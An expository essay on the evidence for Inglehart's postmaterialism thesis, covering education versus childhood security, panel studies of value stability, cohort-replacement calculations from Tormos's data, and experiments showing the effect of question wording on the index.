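Among individuals, education has by far the largest coefficient. Each extra year of schooling adds about 0.1 to the score, which runs from 1 to 3. A group that left school at 18 would therefore have an index about 40 points higher than one that left at 14. GNP per head in youth has a tiny effect, in the direction opposite to the one predicted. In separate regressions for the eight countries, it is not significant in any, whereas current inflation significantly reduces postmaterialism in five.

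Duch and Taylor conclude that early economic conditions have no lasting effect. They argue that younger generations are more postmaterialist because they are better educated, and that the remaining difference is mostly a reaction to current prices. After they adjusted the scores for education and current inflation, the generations differed very little, and in 1976 and 1977 the oldest generation scored higher than some younger ones.

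Duch and Taylor's finding about inflation is convincing, although it partly reflects the survey item on rising prices. Their finding about youth is weaker because they left out everyone born before 1939, for lack of good economic statistics before 1950. The oldest people in their sample were small children when the war ended and 11 in the early 1950s, so hardly anyone in it remembered the Depression. In the 1970 surveys, more than half of the index gap between the youngest and oldest respondents lay among people over 25, most of whom were too old for Duch and Taylor's study. The study compared prosperous childhoods with slightly more prosperous ones, so its regression couldn't show much of an effect of early hardship.

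Age, survey year and birth year are also hard to separate here. Western Europe's real GNP per head rose almost continuously between 1951 and 1975, so GNP in youth closely tracks year of birth. Once the regression includes age and conditions at the time of the survey, little independent variation in early conditions is left. In the regression on cohort averages, the age coefficient of -.37 could arise because people become more materialist as they get older or because people born earlier grew up poorer. Duch and Taylor choose the first explanation, but it fits badly with the roughly level lines that Inglehart found for each generation.

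### Education as a rival explanation

Duch and Taylor argue that education matters because two of the four survey goals, free speech and more say for the people, are democratic principles. Schools teach these principles or expose pupils to people who hold them. A generation with more schooling would therefore choose these two goals more often even if it had grown up no richer.

Inglehart reads the same correlation differently, treating education as the best available sign of how well off a respondent's parents were, because children from richer families in Western Europe were much more likely to go to secondary school or university. He conceded in 1971 that his data couldn't separate the effect of schooling from that of parental wealth, and thought both probably contributed.

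The disagreement affects how to read the regressions. Suppose that growing up in a prosperous decade raises a generation's index by 20 points: 15 because more of its members can afford to stay at school, and 5 for other reasons. A regression that holds schooling constant will estimate only the 5-point effect that prosperity has apart from schooling, not the total effect of 20. Duch and Taylor's small coefficients for GNP in youth therefore can't rule out an effect of early security that works through education.

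The 1970 surveys suggest that schooling doesn't fully explain the age gap in values. In West Germany the share of people with more than primary education rose least between the oldest and youngest groups, yet the age gap was the second largest. Among people with only primary schooling, the gap was still 49 points in Italy, 47 in West Germany, 33 in Belgium, 32 in Britain and 29 in France. In the Netherlands it was only one point, but that figure is based on just 40 young people. Most young Dutch people had more than primary education by then, so the few who did not were probably unusually disadvantaged. The same change in who leaves school early should have reduced the gap in the other countries too, so it is more impressive that large gaps remained there.

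Inglehart's later data are also a problem for the education account. People born between 1966 and 1985 generally stayed in education longer than those born just after the war but were no more postmaterialist.

Duch and Taylor's best evidence for an effect of schooling itself comes from the Soviet Union, where education was free and the state guaranteed a basic livelihood. In such a country, they argue, schooling is a much weaker sign of how secure a person's childhood was. Yet in a 1990 survey of 1,397 people in the European part of the country, education still predicted postmaterialism, with a standardized coefficient of .18, while the number of consumer goods in the household did not. The children of officials and professionals had advantages in Soviet education, so family background may explain some of the effect. But education in this survey is unlikely to be only a stand-in for childhood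 wealth.

They also report a correlation of -.96 between a Soviet generation's postmaterialism and the economic growth rate when that generation was about 11. This rests on only five age groups. Soviet growth slowed steadily from the 1960s while younger people became steadily more postmaterialist, and any two steady trends will correlate strongly. Living standards can also keep rising when growth slows. An economy that grows by 2% a year still gives each generation a richer childhood than the last, so the youngest could be both the most postmaterialist and the most secure. But Inglehart's theory doesn't explain why the differences between generations were so large when growth was slowing.

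Direct information about respondents' childhoods would help settle the matter. In *Melvin Kohn, Ronald Inglehart en de verklaring van cultureel conservatisme*, the Dutch sociologist Dick Houtman used a representative sample of the Dutch population to test the idea that growing up in affluence leads people to value individual liberty, and rejected it. Thomas Trump's *Value Formation and Postmaterialism* (1991) studied schoolchildren, who are still in their formative years and differ little in amount of schooling, and found no evidence that economic conditions affected how they ranked the four goals. Trump's result bears most directly on whether early conditions shape people's priorities, but Duch and Taylor, who cite it in support, acknowledge that the study's design has limitations.

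### The dispute over the pre-war generations

Paul Abramson and Inglehart replied to Duch and Taylor in *Education, Security, and Postmaterialism* (1994). They objected that the study had excluded everyone born before the war, and that education depends heavily on parental background. They also argued, correctly, that a strong effect of current inflation doesn't rule out lasting differences between generations. If inflation lowers everybody's index by 20 points, a generation that started at 0 falls to -20 and one that started at -30 falls to -50, so the gap between them is still 30 points.

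*A Reply to Abramson and Inglehart's "Education, Security, and Postmaterialism"* (Duch and Taylor, 1994) extended the analysis to people who had grown up at any time in the twentieth century, using comparable economic data for Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, Denmark and France. The results hardly changed. Education had a standardized coefficient of .28 and current inflation had one of -.13. In separate analyses of the five countries, none showed a positive relationship between GNP per head in youth and postmaterialism, and in Denmark and the Netherlands the relationship was negative.

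This test is better than the first because the Depression and the war interrupted the rise of GNP, so early conditions are no longer almost perfectly correlated with year of birth. If growing up poor had a strong effect apart from its effect on schooling, it should have appeared here. But the test still holds education constant, and national income is a crude measure of a child's security during the war, when a family's safety depended more on bombing and occupation than on GNP.

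Under Inglehart's theory, rapid economic growth should produce large differences between neighbouring generations, so Duch and Taylor also examined changes from one generation to the next. Economic growth during youth had a standardized coefficient of .10, which wasn't significant, compared with .42 for the change in education. This analysis had only 65 cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

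Duch and Taylor fairly complain that Abramson and Inglehart responded largely with simple correlations, including one of .88 between a region's income per head and its share of postmaterialists. Like the comparisons between rich and poor countries, this correlation can't separate the effects of present prosperity from those of early prosperity, so it fits both theories. Abramson and Inglehart also used the twelve-item index in their charts, whereas Duch and Taylor had criticized the four-item version.

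### Recessions in early adulthood

Later work by economists improved on comparisons between whole countries by comparing people born in the same year who grew up in different regions of one country. For example, two Americans born in 1960 might come from different regions, one that suffered a severe recession when they were 20 and one that escaped it. They are the same age in any given survey, so neither ageing nor the survey year can explain a difference between them. The recession could explain it, as could any other differences between the regions that the researchers haven't allowed for.

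Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo applied this method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, in *Growing up in a Recession* (2014). People who had experienced a regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort and to favour government redistribution, and the effect lasted for many years. However, these are beliefs and political attitudes rather than value priorities.

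*Macroeconomic Conditions When Young Shape Job Preferences for Life* (2023), by Maria Cotofan and colleagues, comes closer to testing the hypothesis. It uses a General Social Survey question in which people rank several features of a job, including a high income and work that feels important. Americans whose regional economy was doing badly when they were young adults gave higher priority to income for the rest of their lives, while those who came of age in a boom gave higher priority to meaningful work. Inglehart expects an effect in this direction, and, as with the postmaterialism index, people had to choose among things that most of them want. The question covers only work, so the result doesn't show that the same people would rank freedom or order differently as national goals.

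In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that Americans who had lived through periods of low stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, even decades later. They estimated how much weight the returns from each year of a person's life had, rather than singling out a formative period. Recent years had more weight than distant ones, and young people reacted to them most strongly because they had fewer earlier years to set against them. This resembles lifelong learning more than a lasting effect of childhood. The outcomes also partly reflect expectations, since people who have seen share prices collapse may expect it to happen again.

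The first two studies find effects of conditions between 18 and 25, well after the age of 10 or 11 that gave the best results for Dalton and for Duch and Taylor. People between 18 and 25 are looking for their first jobs, so a recession affects them directly, whereas a child of 10 notices it mainly through her parents. If priorities about work form when people start working, they may form too late to fit Inglehart's theory, which refers to conditions before adulthood. They would still form early enough to distinguish one generation from another for half a century, which is the part of the theory that matters for forecasting.

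### Whether individuals keep their priorities

Inglehart followed generations through surveys of different people each time. Such surveys can miss changes in individuals, because a generation's average can stay level if equal numbers of its members move in each direction. To find out whether individuals keep their priorities, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly, in what is called a panel survey.

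Panels can reveal two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to one another, and a correlation between their earlier and later scores measures it. Mean stability means that the group's average stays the same. Here are invented scores for how much three people value security, with two possible results twenty years later:

| | Age 30 | Age 50, result A | Age 50, result B |
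|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Marek | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Olga | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In result A everyone values security more than before, and the average has risen by two points. Olga still values it most and Lena least, so rank-order stability is perfect. In result B the average hasn't changed, but Lena and Olga have exchanged places. The formative-years hypothesis predicts high rank-order stability, but it allows for temporary changes in the average, as when inflation makes everyone more materialist. If a shift like the one in result A lasted, it would count against the hypothesis, but a study that reports only correlations would miss it.

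The first panel results seemed to contradict Inglehart's claim that priorities set in youth last for life. Jan van Deth's *The Persistence of Materialist and Post-Materialist Value Orientations* (1983) used a panel of Dutch people interviewed twice, five years apart, and found considerable instability in their answers.

But people can give different answers without having changed their priorities. A respondent who cares about order and free speech almost equally may choose one in the first survey and the other in the next. Under simple assumptions, the correlation between answers in the two surveys equals the real stability of priorities multiplied by the reliability of the question. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is .6 and priorities haven't changed, the correlation will be only .6. If the correlation is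 .5, the implied real stability is .5/.6, or about .83.

De Graaf, Hagenaars and Luijkx (1989), in *Intragenerational stability of postmaterialism in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States*, used several indicators to estimate the stable priority behind people's answers. They allowed for the ranking format, in which putting one goal first rules out putting another first, and for any lasting concern a person might have with a single item, such as crime. After these corrections, they found that postmaterialist values were very stable during adulthood, especially in the Netherlands and the United States. Van Deth had studied one of these countries, so the result suggests that unreliable answers account for much of the instability he found. But the correction depends on the model being right, and with only two interviews it is hard to tell a careless answer from a real change of mind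 that lasted a year.

A third interview helps to tell them apart. Suppose Marek scores 3 in the first interview and 5 in the second. If he has really changed his mind, his third score should be close to 5, and the first score should give no further help in predicting it. If he has a settled view and his answers merely vary around it, the first two scores are equally good guides, and the best prediction lies equally far from both. In a regression,

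third score = constant + *a* × first score + *b* × second score

a lasting change implies that *a* is close to zero, and a settled view implies that *a* and *b* are equal.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). They used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, which interviewed each person three times at two-year intervals. For most questions, a model of settled views fitted the answers better than a model of lasting change. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, as the formative-years hypothesis predicts, and on prominent public issues. Most of the questions concerned attitudes and behaviour rather than the ranking of broad goals. This probably strengthens the evidence for stable priorities, because values are supposed to be more stable than attitudes.

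However, a change too slow to notice over four years could be large over forty. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (2023), Philipp Lersch analysed 428 measures from six longer-running panels in five countries. He found that people's attitudes and values keep changing in adulthood, although early differences between people also last. His results suggest that short panels make people's attitudes and values look more stable than they are.

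Even if people's priorities never changed in adulthood, that would not show what had fixed them. A panel study that follows people from age 25 can show that someone still puts security first at 60, but not whether this is because his family was poor, he left school at 15 or his father thought the same. The case that priorities last is therefore considerably stronger than the case that material conditions in childhood set them. The study of job preferences by Cotofan and colleagues comes closest to connecting the two, because it links economic conditions in early adulthood to what people rank first decades later.

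## How long value change lags behind material change

### A model with two speeds

If people's priorities depend partly on how secure they were when young and partly on how secure they are now, a society responds to a change in security at two speeds. A simple model shows how far apart these speeds are. For people born in the same year,

priority = constant + *b* × security at age 15 + *c* × security now

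The society-wide value is the average across birth cohorts, weighted by each cohort's share of the adult population. If only conditions in youth matter, *c* is zero, and if only present conditions matter, *b* is zero.

Suppose adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, so that each year a sixtieth of them die and new 18-year-olds take their place. Security rises by one unit in year 0 and stays there. The *c* part of the response comes at once, because everybody is now more secure. The *b* part affects only people who turn 15 after the rise, and the first of them become adults three years later. From then on they make up another sixtieth of the adult population every year. Between 3 and 63 years after the rise, the average has therefore changed by

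*c* + *b* × (years since the rise - 3) / 60

With *b* = 20 and *c* = 10 points on the percentage difference index, this gives:

| Years since the rise | Effect of present security | Effect of security in youth | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 33 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 63 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The effect of security in youth is half complete after 33 years and fully complete after 63, when people who were 15 when security rose reach 78. Inglehart expects the effect to begin later, 15 or 20 years after an era of prosperity starts, because he has in mind people who spent their whole childhood in it. If security at birth mattered instead, the effect would begin after 18 years, be half complete after 48 and be fully complete after 78. In either case, most of the delay comes from the length of adult life.

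The share of the shift that takes place within cohorts also changes over time. In the table, it falls from the whole shift after 3 years to half after 33 and a third after 63, although *b* and *c* stay the same. A researcher who finds that half of a change took place within cohorts can therefore infer little about *b* and *c* without knowing when security rose.

Cohort replacement also has a maximum speed. Each year it raises the average by a sixtieth of the gap between the people who enter adulthood and the people who die. In the 1970 survey that Inglehart's first article used, West Germans aged 16 to 24 scored +2 and those aged 65 and over scored -54. With a gap of 56 points, replacement could add a little under one point a year. But the West German index rose from -36.5 in 1981 to +4.3 in 1987, according to Eurobarometer figures compiled in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*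 (Tormos 2012). Replacement can explain about 6 of those 41 points, so the rest must come from adults who changed their answers.

### Freezing the population of 1970

Abramson and Inglehart separate the effect of replacement from change within cohorts by adapting a procedure that the political scientist Philip Converse used to study party loyalty. They imagine a population in which nobody dies and nobody comes of age after 1970. To calculate its index in a later year, they take each cohort's score in that year but weight it by the cohort's share of the 1970 sample. Any change in this imagined population must have occurred within cohorts. Replacement accounts for the difference between this change and the change in the actual population.

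In *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, Abramson and Inglehart (1992) applied the method to surveys up to 1990. They concluded that replacement was the major force behind the growth of postmaterialism in France, Italy and Ireland, and contributed to it in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In Belgium, where postmaterialism hardly grew, they thought replacement might have prevented a move towards materialism.

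Tormos, a political scientist in Barcelona, extended the series to 1999 for the six countries that Inglehart first surveyed. His tables give each generation's index and its share of the combined sample:

| Born | Share 1970 | Share 1989 | Share 1999 | Index 1970 | Index 1989 | Index 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1906 | 17% | 1% | 0% | -52 | -30 | -25 |
| 1906-15 | 15% | 5% | 1% | -44 | -30 | -26 |
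| 1916-25 | 14% | 13% | 6% | -31 | -21 | -38 |
| 1926-35 | 18% | 14% | 13% | -28 | -14 | -31 |
| 1936-45 | 18% | 15% | 14% | -19 | -7 | -13 |
| 1946-54 | 18% | 15% | 14% | +4 | +3 | -12 |
| 1955-64 | | 18% | 17% | | +8 | -8 |
| 1965-74 | | 20% | 20% | | +11 | -5 |
| From 1975 | | | 15% | | | +1 |

The following results are arithmetic from these rounded figures, not results that Tormos reports. Multiplying each generation's index by its share and adding up gives -27.5 for 1970 and -3.4 for 1989, a rise of 24.1 points. For the frozen population in 1989, the sum uses the 1989 scores with the 1970 shares:

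0.17 × (-30) + 0.15 × (-30) + 0.14 × (-21) + 0.18 × (-14) + 0.18 × (-7) + 0.18 × 3 = -15.8

The frozen population therefore rose by 11.7 points, which is 49% of the total, and replacement added the other 12.4.

When the same calculation is run for 1999, only 26% of the change since 1970 appears to have taken place within cohorts. The actual index was then -12.3, up 15.2 points since 1970, and the frozen index was -23.6, up 4.0. The within-cohort share is smaller than for 1989 because every generation born between 1916 and 1974 became more materialist during the 1990s, most of them by 15 points or more. Replacement contributed almost as much by 1999 (11.3 points) as by 1989, so the choice of end year mainly affects the within-cohort part.

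### The weight of a few very old people

The frozen population also gives a lot of weight to a cohort that has almost disappeared. People born before 1906 make up 17% of it in every year, but in 1999 they were under half a percent of about 6,000 respondents, at most about 30 people, all aged 93 or over. Their index fell from 0 in 1997 to -25 in 1999. This alone lowers the frozen average by more than 4 points, as much as the entire within-cohort rise between 1970 and 1999. Selective survival probably also makes people of that age more postmaterialist than their generation once was.

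Abramson and Inglehart saw this problem. They stopped using the scores of people born before 1906 after the 1973 survey, and those of people born between 1906 and 1915 after 1982. In place of the missing scores, they kept each generation at the average of its last two usable ones. This table shows how much the treatment of the oldest generations matters, again by arithmetic from Tormos's figures:

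| Treatment of the oldest generations | Within-cohort change, 1970-89 | Within-cohort change, 1970-99 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as measured | +11.7 (49% of the rise) | +4.0 (26%) |
| Those born before 1906 kept at their 1970 score | +8.0 (33%) | -0.6 |
| Abramson and Inglehart's rule | +5.1 (21%) | -4.1 |

A negative figure means that the surviving generations became slightly more materialist, so that replacement produced more than the whole rise.

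Abramson and Inglehart's rule probably understates within-cohort change. It fixes the score of people born between 1906 and 1915 at their average for 1981 and 1982, when the index was low for nearly everyone, and so excludes them from the recovery that followed. Fixing only the oldest group's score, at its 1970 level, seems a fairer compromise. On that basis, about a third of the change up to 1989 was within cohorts, but none of the net change up to 1999 was.

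### Tormos's case that adults learn

Tormos himself puts the within-cohort share much higher, at 63% to 76%. He fitted a straight line through all the surveys from 1970 to 1999 instead of comparing two years. The line for the actual population rises by 26.8 points, and the lines for four versions of the frozen population rise by 16.9 to 20.5 points.

Using every survey prevents any single end year from deciding the result. But a straight line fits the index badly, because the index fell in the 1970s, rose steeply from 1981 to 1989 and then fell again. Tormos's line for the actual population rises from -31.9 to -5.1, while the index itself rose from about -27.5 to -12.3. The fitted rise is therefore nearly twice the real one, and much of the extra rise occurs within cohorts.

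Three of his four versions also drop a generation once it falls below 2%, 5% or 10% of the sample. This avoids relying on a few very old people, but it raises the average even if nobody changes, because the generations that drop out are the most materialist. For example, leaving the two oldest generations out of the 1970 figures raises the index from -27.5 to -17.8. The estimates of 67% to 76% come from these versions, so they count some of the effect of deaths as learning. The 63% estimate avoids this, but gives full weight to the tiny oldest group.

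Tormos then tested whether the series fluctuate around a fixed level, as they should if adults' values are stable apart from temporary disturbances. He used the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that shocks have permanent effects, so a series has no fixed level to return to. He could not reject this hypothesis for the actual series or any of the frozen ones. This is weak evidence of lasting change, because with so few surveys, a series that returns slowly to its old level could easily give the same result.

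His analysis of inflation gives him better support. He modelled the index as

index this year = *r* × index last year - *k* × inflation this year

Tormos estimated *r* at 0.66 and *k* at 0.88 for the actual population. If inflation falls by one point and stays down, the index rises by 0.88 points in the same year and eventually by 0.88 / (1 - 0.66), or about 2.6 points. For the frozen populations, *r* was about 0.8 and *k* about 0.6. These populations contain more old people, so he infers that people adjust more slowly as they age but never stop.

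The early surveys fit this idea. Between 1970 and 1973, the youngest generation's index fell by 12 points, and no other generation's fell by more than 5. But a response to inflation may show only that the survey item on rising prices has become more or less urgent. Tormos thinks general prosperity was the real cause of the rise, but he couldn't test this because he did not include national income or unemployment in the model.

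Tormos concludes that conditions in youth set each generation's starting point, and that adults then keep adjusting their values as conditions change. On this view, a cohort effect and a period effect are the same kind of influence at different ages. A recession changes Lena's values at 18 and, to a lesser extent, her mother's at 45. In the model above, *b* and *c* would then be two points on a curve of sensitivity that declines with age. He notes that worse conditions could therefore undo value change faster than generational replacement alone would allow.

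In *The Rhythm of Modernization*, Tormos (2020) used surveys from many countries to extend the argument to religion and morality. He reports that many baby boomers who were churchgoing, morally conservative materialists in their youth later left the church and became tolerant postmaterialists. His earlier tables don't show a net shift toward postmaterialism over the whole period. The generation born between 1946 and 1954 scored +4 on the postmaterialism index in 1970, -27 in 1981 and -12 in 1999, so whether it seems to have become more postmaterialist depends on the starting year. Many individuals could still have made the change he describes.

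### Whether period effects cancel out

Tormos disputes Inglehart's assumption that period effects cancel out in the long run. That assumption holds only if conditions return to where they started. In the model, the term *c* × (security now) makes no difference between two dates with equal security, but it makes a lasting difference if security is higher at the second.

Postmaterialism showed no net change within cohorts between 1970 and 1999, once the oldest group is kept at its 1970 score. This appears to support Inglehart, but it doesn't mean that adults are unresponsive, since the same generations moved a long way up and down in between. The lack of net change may also reflect two real effects that offset each other. Inflation was lower in 1999 than in 1970, which on Tormos's estimates should have made every generation more postmaterialist, so something must have pushed the other way.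 It could have been the unemployment and welfare cuts that Inglehart mentions, or ageing, which he rules out.

In 1987, Abramson and Inglehart projected how far generational replacement would raise postmaterialism, but by 1990 it had grown more than they expected. All six generations they could follow from 1985 to 1990 had become more postmaterialist. They explained that they could estimate future replacement but not future period effects.

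### The forecast of 1971 and its record

Inglehart opened his 1971 article with the cautious claim that a transformation "may be taking place" in the political cultures of advanced industrial societies. It's possible to work out what replacement alone would have predicted from the 1970 survey. Keep every generation at its 1970 score, assume that all newcomers resemble the youngest generation of 1970 (+4), and apply the shares that each generation had in later surveys. The results, by arithmetic from Tormos's tables, are:

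| Year | Replacement alone | Actual index |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | | -28 |
| 1981 | -17 | -35 |
| 1989 | -11 | -3 |
| 1999 | -6 | -12 |

Over three decades, this forecast correctly predicts a rise in the index but overstates it by about 6 points. It fails over one decade, predicting a rise of about 10 points between 1970 and 1981, when the index fell by 8. Replacement is slow and fairly steady, so its effect is visible only over periods long enough for good and bad years to offset each other.

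In his 2008 article, Inglehart derives from the 1970 data the more specific prediction that postmaterialists should become as numerous as materialists over the following four decades, as the older generations died. He reports that this had happened by 2006. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the six countries, and by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. The United States had gone from three materialists for every postmaterialist to two postmaterialists for every materialist.

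This is an impressive record for a forecast about culture, but the change was uneven. In Tormos's figures, the index rose between 1970 and 1999 in the Netherlands (from -11 to +8), West Germany (-36 to -10) and France (-27 to -5), but fell in Italy (-24 to -30) and Belgium (-18 to -21). Inglehart finds a net shift towards postmaterialism by 2006 in every country he compares, but he leaves out Belgium, which had no survey that year.

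Replacement also can't explain the last part of the rise. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, the four post-war generations scored between -12 and +1. Inglehart's chart switches to the World Values Survey for its last two points, and in 2006 it shows all four generations at about +5. If the two surveys are comparable, these generations gained about 4 to 17 points in seven years without anyone being replaced. If they aren't, some of the rise comes from the change of survey. Either way, Inglehart's prediction came true partly for reasons other than generational replacement.

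The agreement among the post-war generations also means that generational replacement will stop changing the average, because replacement has an effect only when new adults differ from the people who die. Suppose 80% of adults belong to generations that score +5 and 20% to pre-war generations that score -20, so the average is 0. The average rises to +5 as the pre-war generations die, then stays there. This is why Inglehart expected the shift to stop after about two more decades. By 2006 the gap between the oldest and youngest generations was already less than half as large as in 1970.

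Abramson and Inglehart had expected a slowdown for a different reason. Birth rates were low in the late 1970s and the 1980s, so fewer young people would enter the adult population in the following decades. That would slow generational replacement even if the young still differed from the old.

### Moral attitudes and topics that are hard to discuss

Generations still differed widely on the broader survival versus self-expression dimension in 2006, so Inglehart expected generational replacement to keep affecting it. One of its items asks whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. In France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, the share of people who answered "never" fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 and over gave that answer, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24.

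Inglehart says that replacement played a major role but was not the only cause, and a rough calculation shows that many adults must also have changed their minds. If adults are spread evenly from age 18 to 78, 58% of the adults of 2006 were already adults in 1981. Even if all of them had been as tolerant as the youngest adults of 1981 and had never changed, 34% of them would still have answered "never", which is 20% of all adults in 2006. To reach a total of 21%, only 3% of the people who became adults after 1981 could have given that answer, which is hard to believe.

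In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), Nicolas Restrepo Ochoa and Stephen Vaisey asked why some opinions change mainly through cohort replacement and others within cohorts. They used 56 World Values Survey questions asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They expected opinions on sensitive topics to change less within cohorts, because such opinions may be central to how people see the world, and because people who rarely discuss a topic seldom learn that others think differently. To measure sensitivity, they surveyed about 800 people online, asking how difficult most people in their country would find it to discuss each question.

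For each question, two regressions are compared. The first predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and the second also lets each cohort's average rise or fall in a straight line over time. Tau is the variance explained by the first divided by the variance explained by the second. A tau near 1 means that including change within cohorts over time explains almost no more of the variance in answers than birth cohort alone.

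More sensitive topics tended to have a higher tau. A one-standard-deviation increase in sensitivity went with a tau about 0.15 higher, a modest but consistent difference across the eight countries. Differences between cohorts explained most of the variation on topics including abortion, euthanasia and divorce, while change within cohorts was more important for confidence in institutions and views on raising children. Overall, sensitive opinions did not clearly change more or less than others.

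However, tau doesn't measure how much of a change in the population's average comes from replacement. If two generations of equal size start at 0 and 40, and both rise by 10 points between two surveys while nobody dies or comes of age, all the change is within cohorts. But tau is still 0.94 (400/425), because the lasting gap between the generations has a variance of 400 and the change over time has a variance of only 25. Attitudes to homosexuality can therefore have a fairly high tau (about 0.67 in the United States) even though many adults changed their minds.

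The straight-line assumption also means that swings that reverse, like the rise and fall of the postmaterialism index around 1989, have little effect on tau. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey chose this deliberately because they were interested in change that continues in one direction. Most people probably find it easier to talk about rising prices than about abortion. If so, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's result suggests that answers to the postmaterialism questions should change within cohorts more readily than moral attitudes do.

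## Whether the same survey answer means the same thing in different conditions

Scores on a values survey can differ between countries or decades because people have different priorities, because one of the questions concerns a problem that is more pressing in some places or times than in others, or because people understand the question differently. The scores alone don't show which of these is the cause.

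### The item on rising prices

Tormos found that postmaterialism falls when inflation rises, as did Duch and Taylor. The way the index is scored may explain this. Respondents count as materialist only if they choose both order and fighting rising prices, so anyone who doesn't choose prices counts as mixed or postmaterialist, however worried they are about money.

Suppose Marek always puts his family's livelihood first and public order second. In 1980, with prices rising by 12% a year, he chooses prices and order from the survey's list of goals and counts as a materialist. By 1985 prices are stable, but his factory is laying people off. The list has no item about jobs, so he chooses order and, for lack of a better option, more say for the people. He now counts as mixed, though his priorities haven't changed.

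The effect on a whole group can be large. In this invented example, inflation falls and half of the people who used to choose prices pick another goal instead:

| Two choices | Class | High inflation | Low inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and prices | Materialist | 40 | 20 |
| Prices and a postmaterialist goal | Mixed | 20 | 10 |
| Order and a postmaterialist goal | Mixed | 20 | 45 |
| More say and free speech | Postmaterialist | 20 | 25 |

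The percentage difference index rises from -20 to +5, although nobody cares less about economic security than before.

### The dispute over unemployment

In the early 1980s, inflation fell steeply in Western Europe while unemployment rose. Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, analysed Eurobarometer surveys from eight countries between 1976 and 1986 and found that postmaterialism was higher when unemployment was higher, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. They attributed this to the survey question, which had an option about rising prices but none about jobs, and concluded that the question's design produced much of the apparent shift towards postmaterialism.

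Inglehart and Abramson replied in *Economic Security and Value Change* (1994). In their regressions for 1970 to 1992, inflation lowered postmaterialism and unemployment had no effect. They attributed the long-term trend to generational replacement. In a later exchange, they and Susan Ellis added a steady time trend to the regressions to represent this replacement, and unemployment was then associated with lower postmaterialism, as their theory requires. Clarke and his colleagues objected that unemployment had also risen over the period, so the trend term could be absorbing unemployment's effect.

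The straight-line trend in the regression could represent anything that changed steadily, so the regression can't show that generational replacement caused the rise. But researchers can calculate the effect of replacement without the regression, from the gaps between generations in the same survey. Inflation doesn't change those gaps if it affects every generation equally. The missing jobs item therefore mainly casts doubt on the change within cohorts, which accounted for at most about half of the rise from 1970 to 1989.

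### Replacing prices with jobs

Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, tested the explanation by changing the question. In February 1996, when inflation in Canada was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%, they sent a questionnaire to a national sample of Canadians, and about 1,400 people answered. A random half of the sample received the standard four goals, and the other half received a list with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". Interviewers carried out similar experiments in western and eastern Germany in 1996 and 1997, using an item on fighting rising unemployment.

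In Canada 15% of the first group put prices first, while 52% of the second group put jobs first. The change also had a large effect on the index:

| Sample | Index with prices | Index with jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | -8 | -27 | 19 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | -14 | -35 | 21 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | -24 | -51 | 27 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | -9 | -37 | 28 |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | -22 | -50 | 28 |

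Respondents received one of the two lists at random, so the two groups should have had much the same priorities. A difference of 19 to 28 points is about as large as the rise in the six-country index between 1970 and 1989.

The effect also depended on what people were worried about, as the explanation predicts. Among Canadians more concerned about unemployment than inflation, the index was -2 with the prices item and -37 with the jobs item. Among those more concerned about inflation, it was -16 with the prices item and -24 with the jobs item.

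In 1997 the German interviewers gave the same people both lists about 15 minutes apart, too short a time for more than a few of them to change their basic values. On average, 34% fell into a different class on the second list. Among western Germans who answered the standard version first, 69% of those classed as postmaterialists were mixed or materialist on the jobs version.

Yet people rank in a broadly similar order on the two versions. In the same group, almost none of those classed as materialists on the standard version were classed as postmaterialists on the other, and only 6% of the postmaterialists were classed as materialists. The published percentages imply a correlation of about .58 between the two classifications, although some correlation is inevitable because the lists share three items. The wording therefore affects how postmaterialist a population appears much more than it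 affects which of its members appear more postmaterialist than others.

Clarke and colleagues concluded that much of the shift recorded since the early 1980s is an artefact of the question. Estimating how much would also require knowing what the jobs version would have shown when inflation was high. If the two versions would have given the same result in West Germany in 1981 but results 21 points apart in 1987, the artefact would account for half of the 41-point rise between those years. But the experiments were run only in 1996 and 1997, so they show that the artefact can be large, but not how much it grew.

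Inglehart and Abramson raised this objection, among others, in *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999). They accepted that inflation affects the answers, but reported that a substantial shift remained after they controlled for it, and that rising unemployment had partly offset the effect of falling inflation. They also argued that support for fighting unemployment is a poor measure of materialism because different groups support it for different reasons. This is plausible because a secure, well-paid teacher might choose jobs out of sympathy for the unemployed. The jobs version may therefore overstate materialism, while the standard version understates it when prices are stable.

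Another of their arguments is weaker. They argued that if unemployment raised the index, eastern Germany should have had more postmaterialists than western Germany in 1997, because its unemployment rate was about twice as high, yet it had fewer. But in the critics' account, the index rises when people worry about jobs instead of prices, and the two regions hardly differed in that: 59% of western Germans and 57% of eastern Germans were more concerned about unemployment than about inflation.

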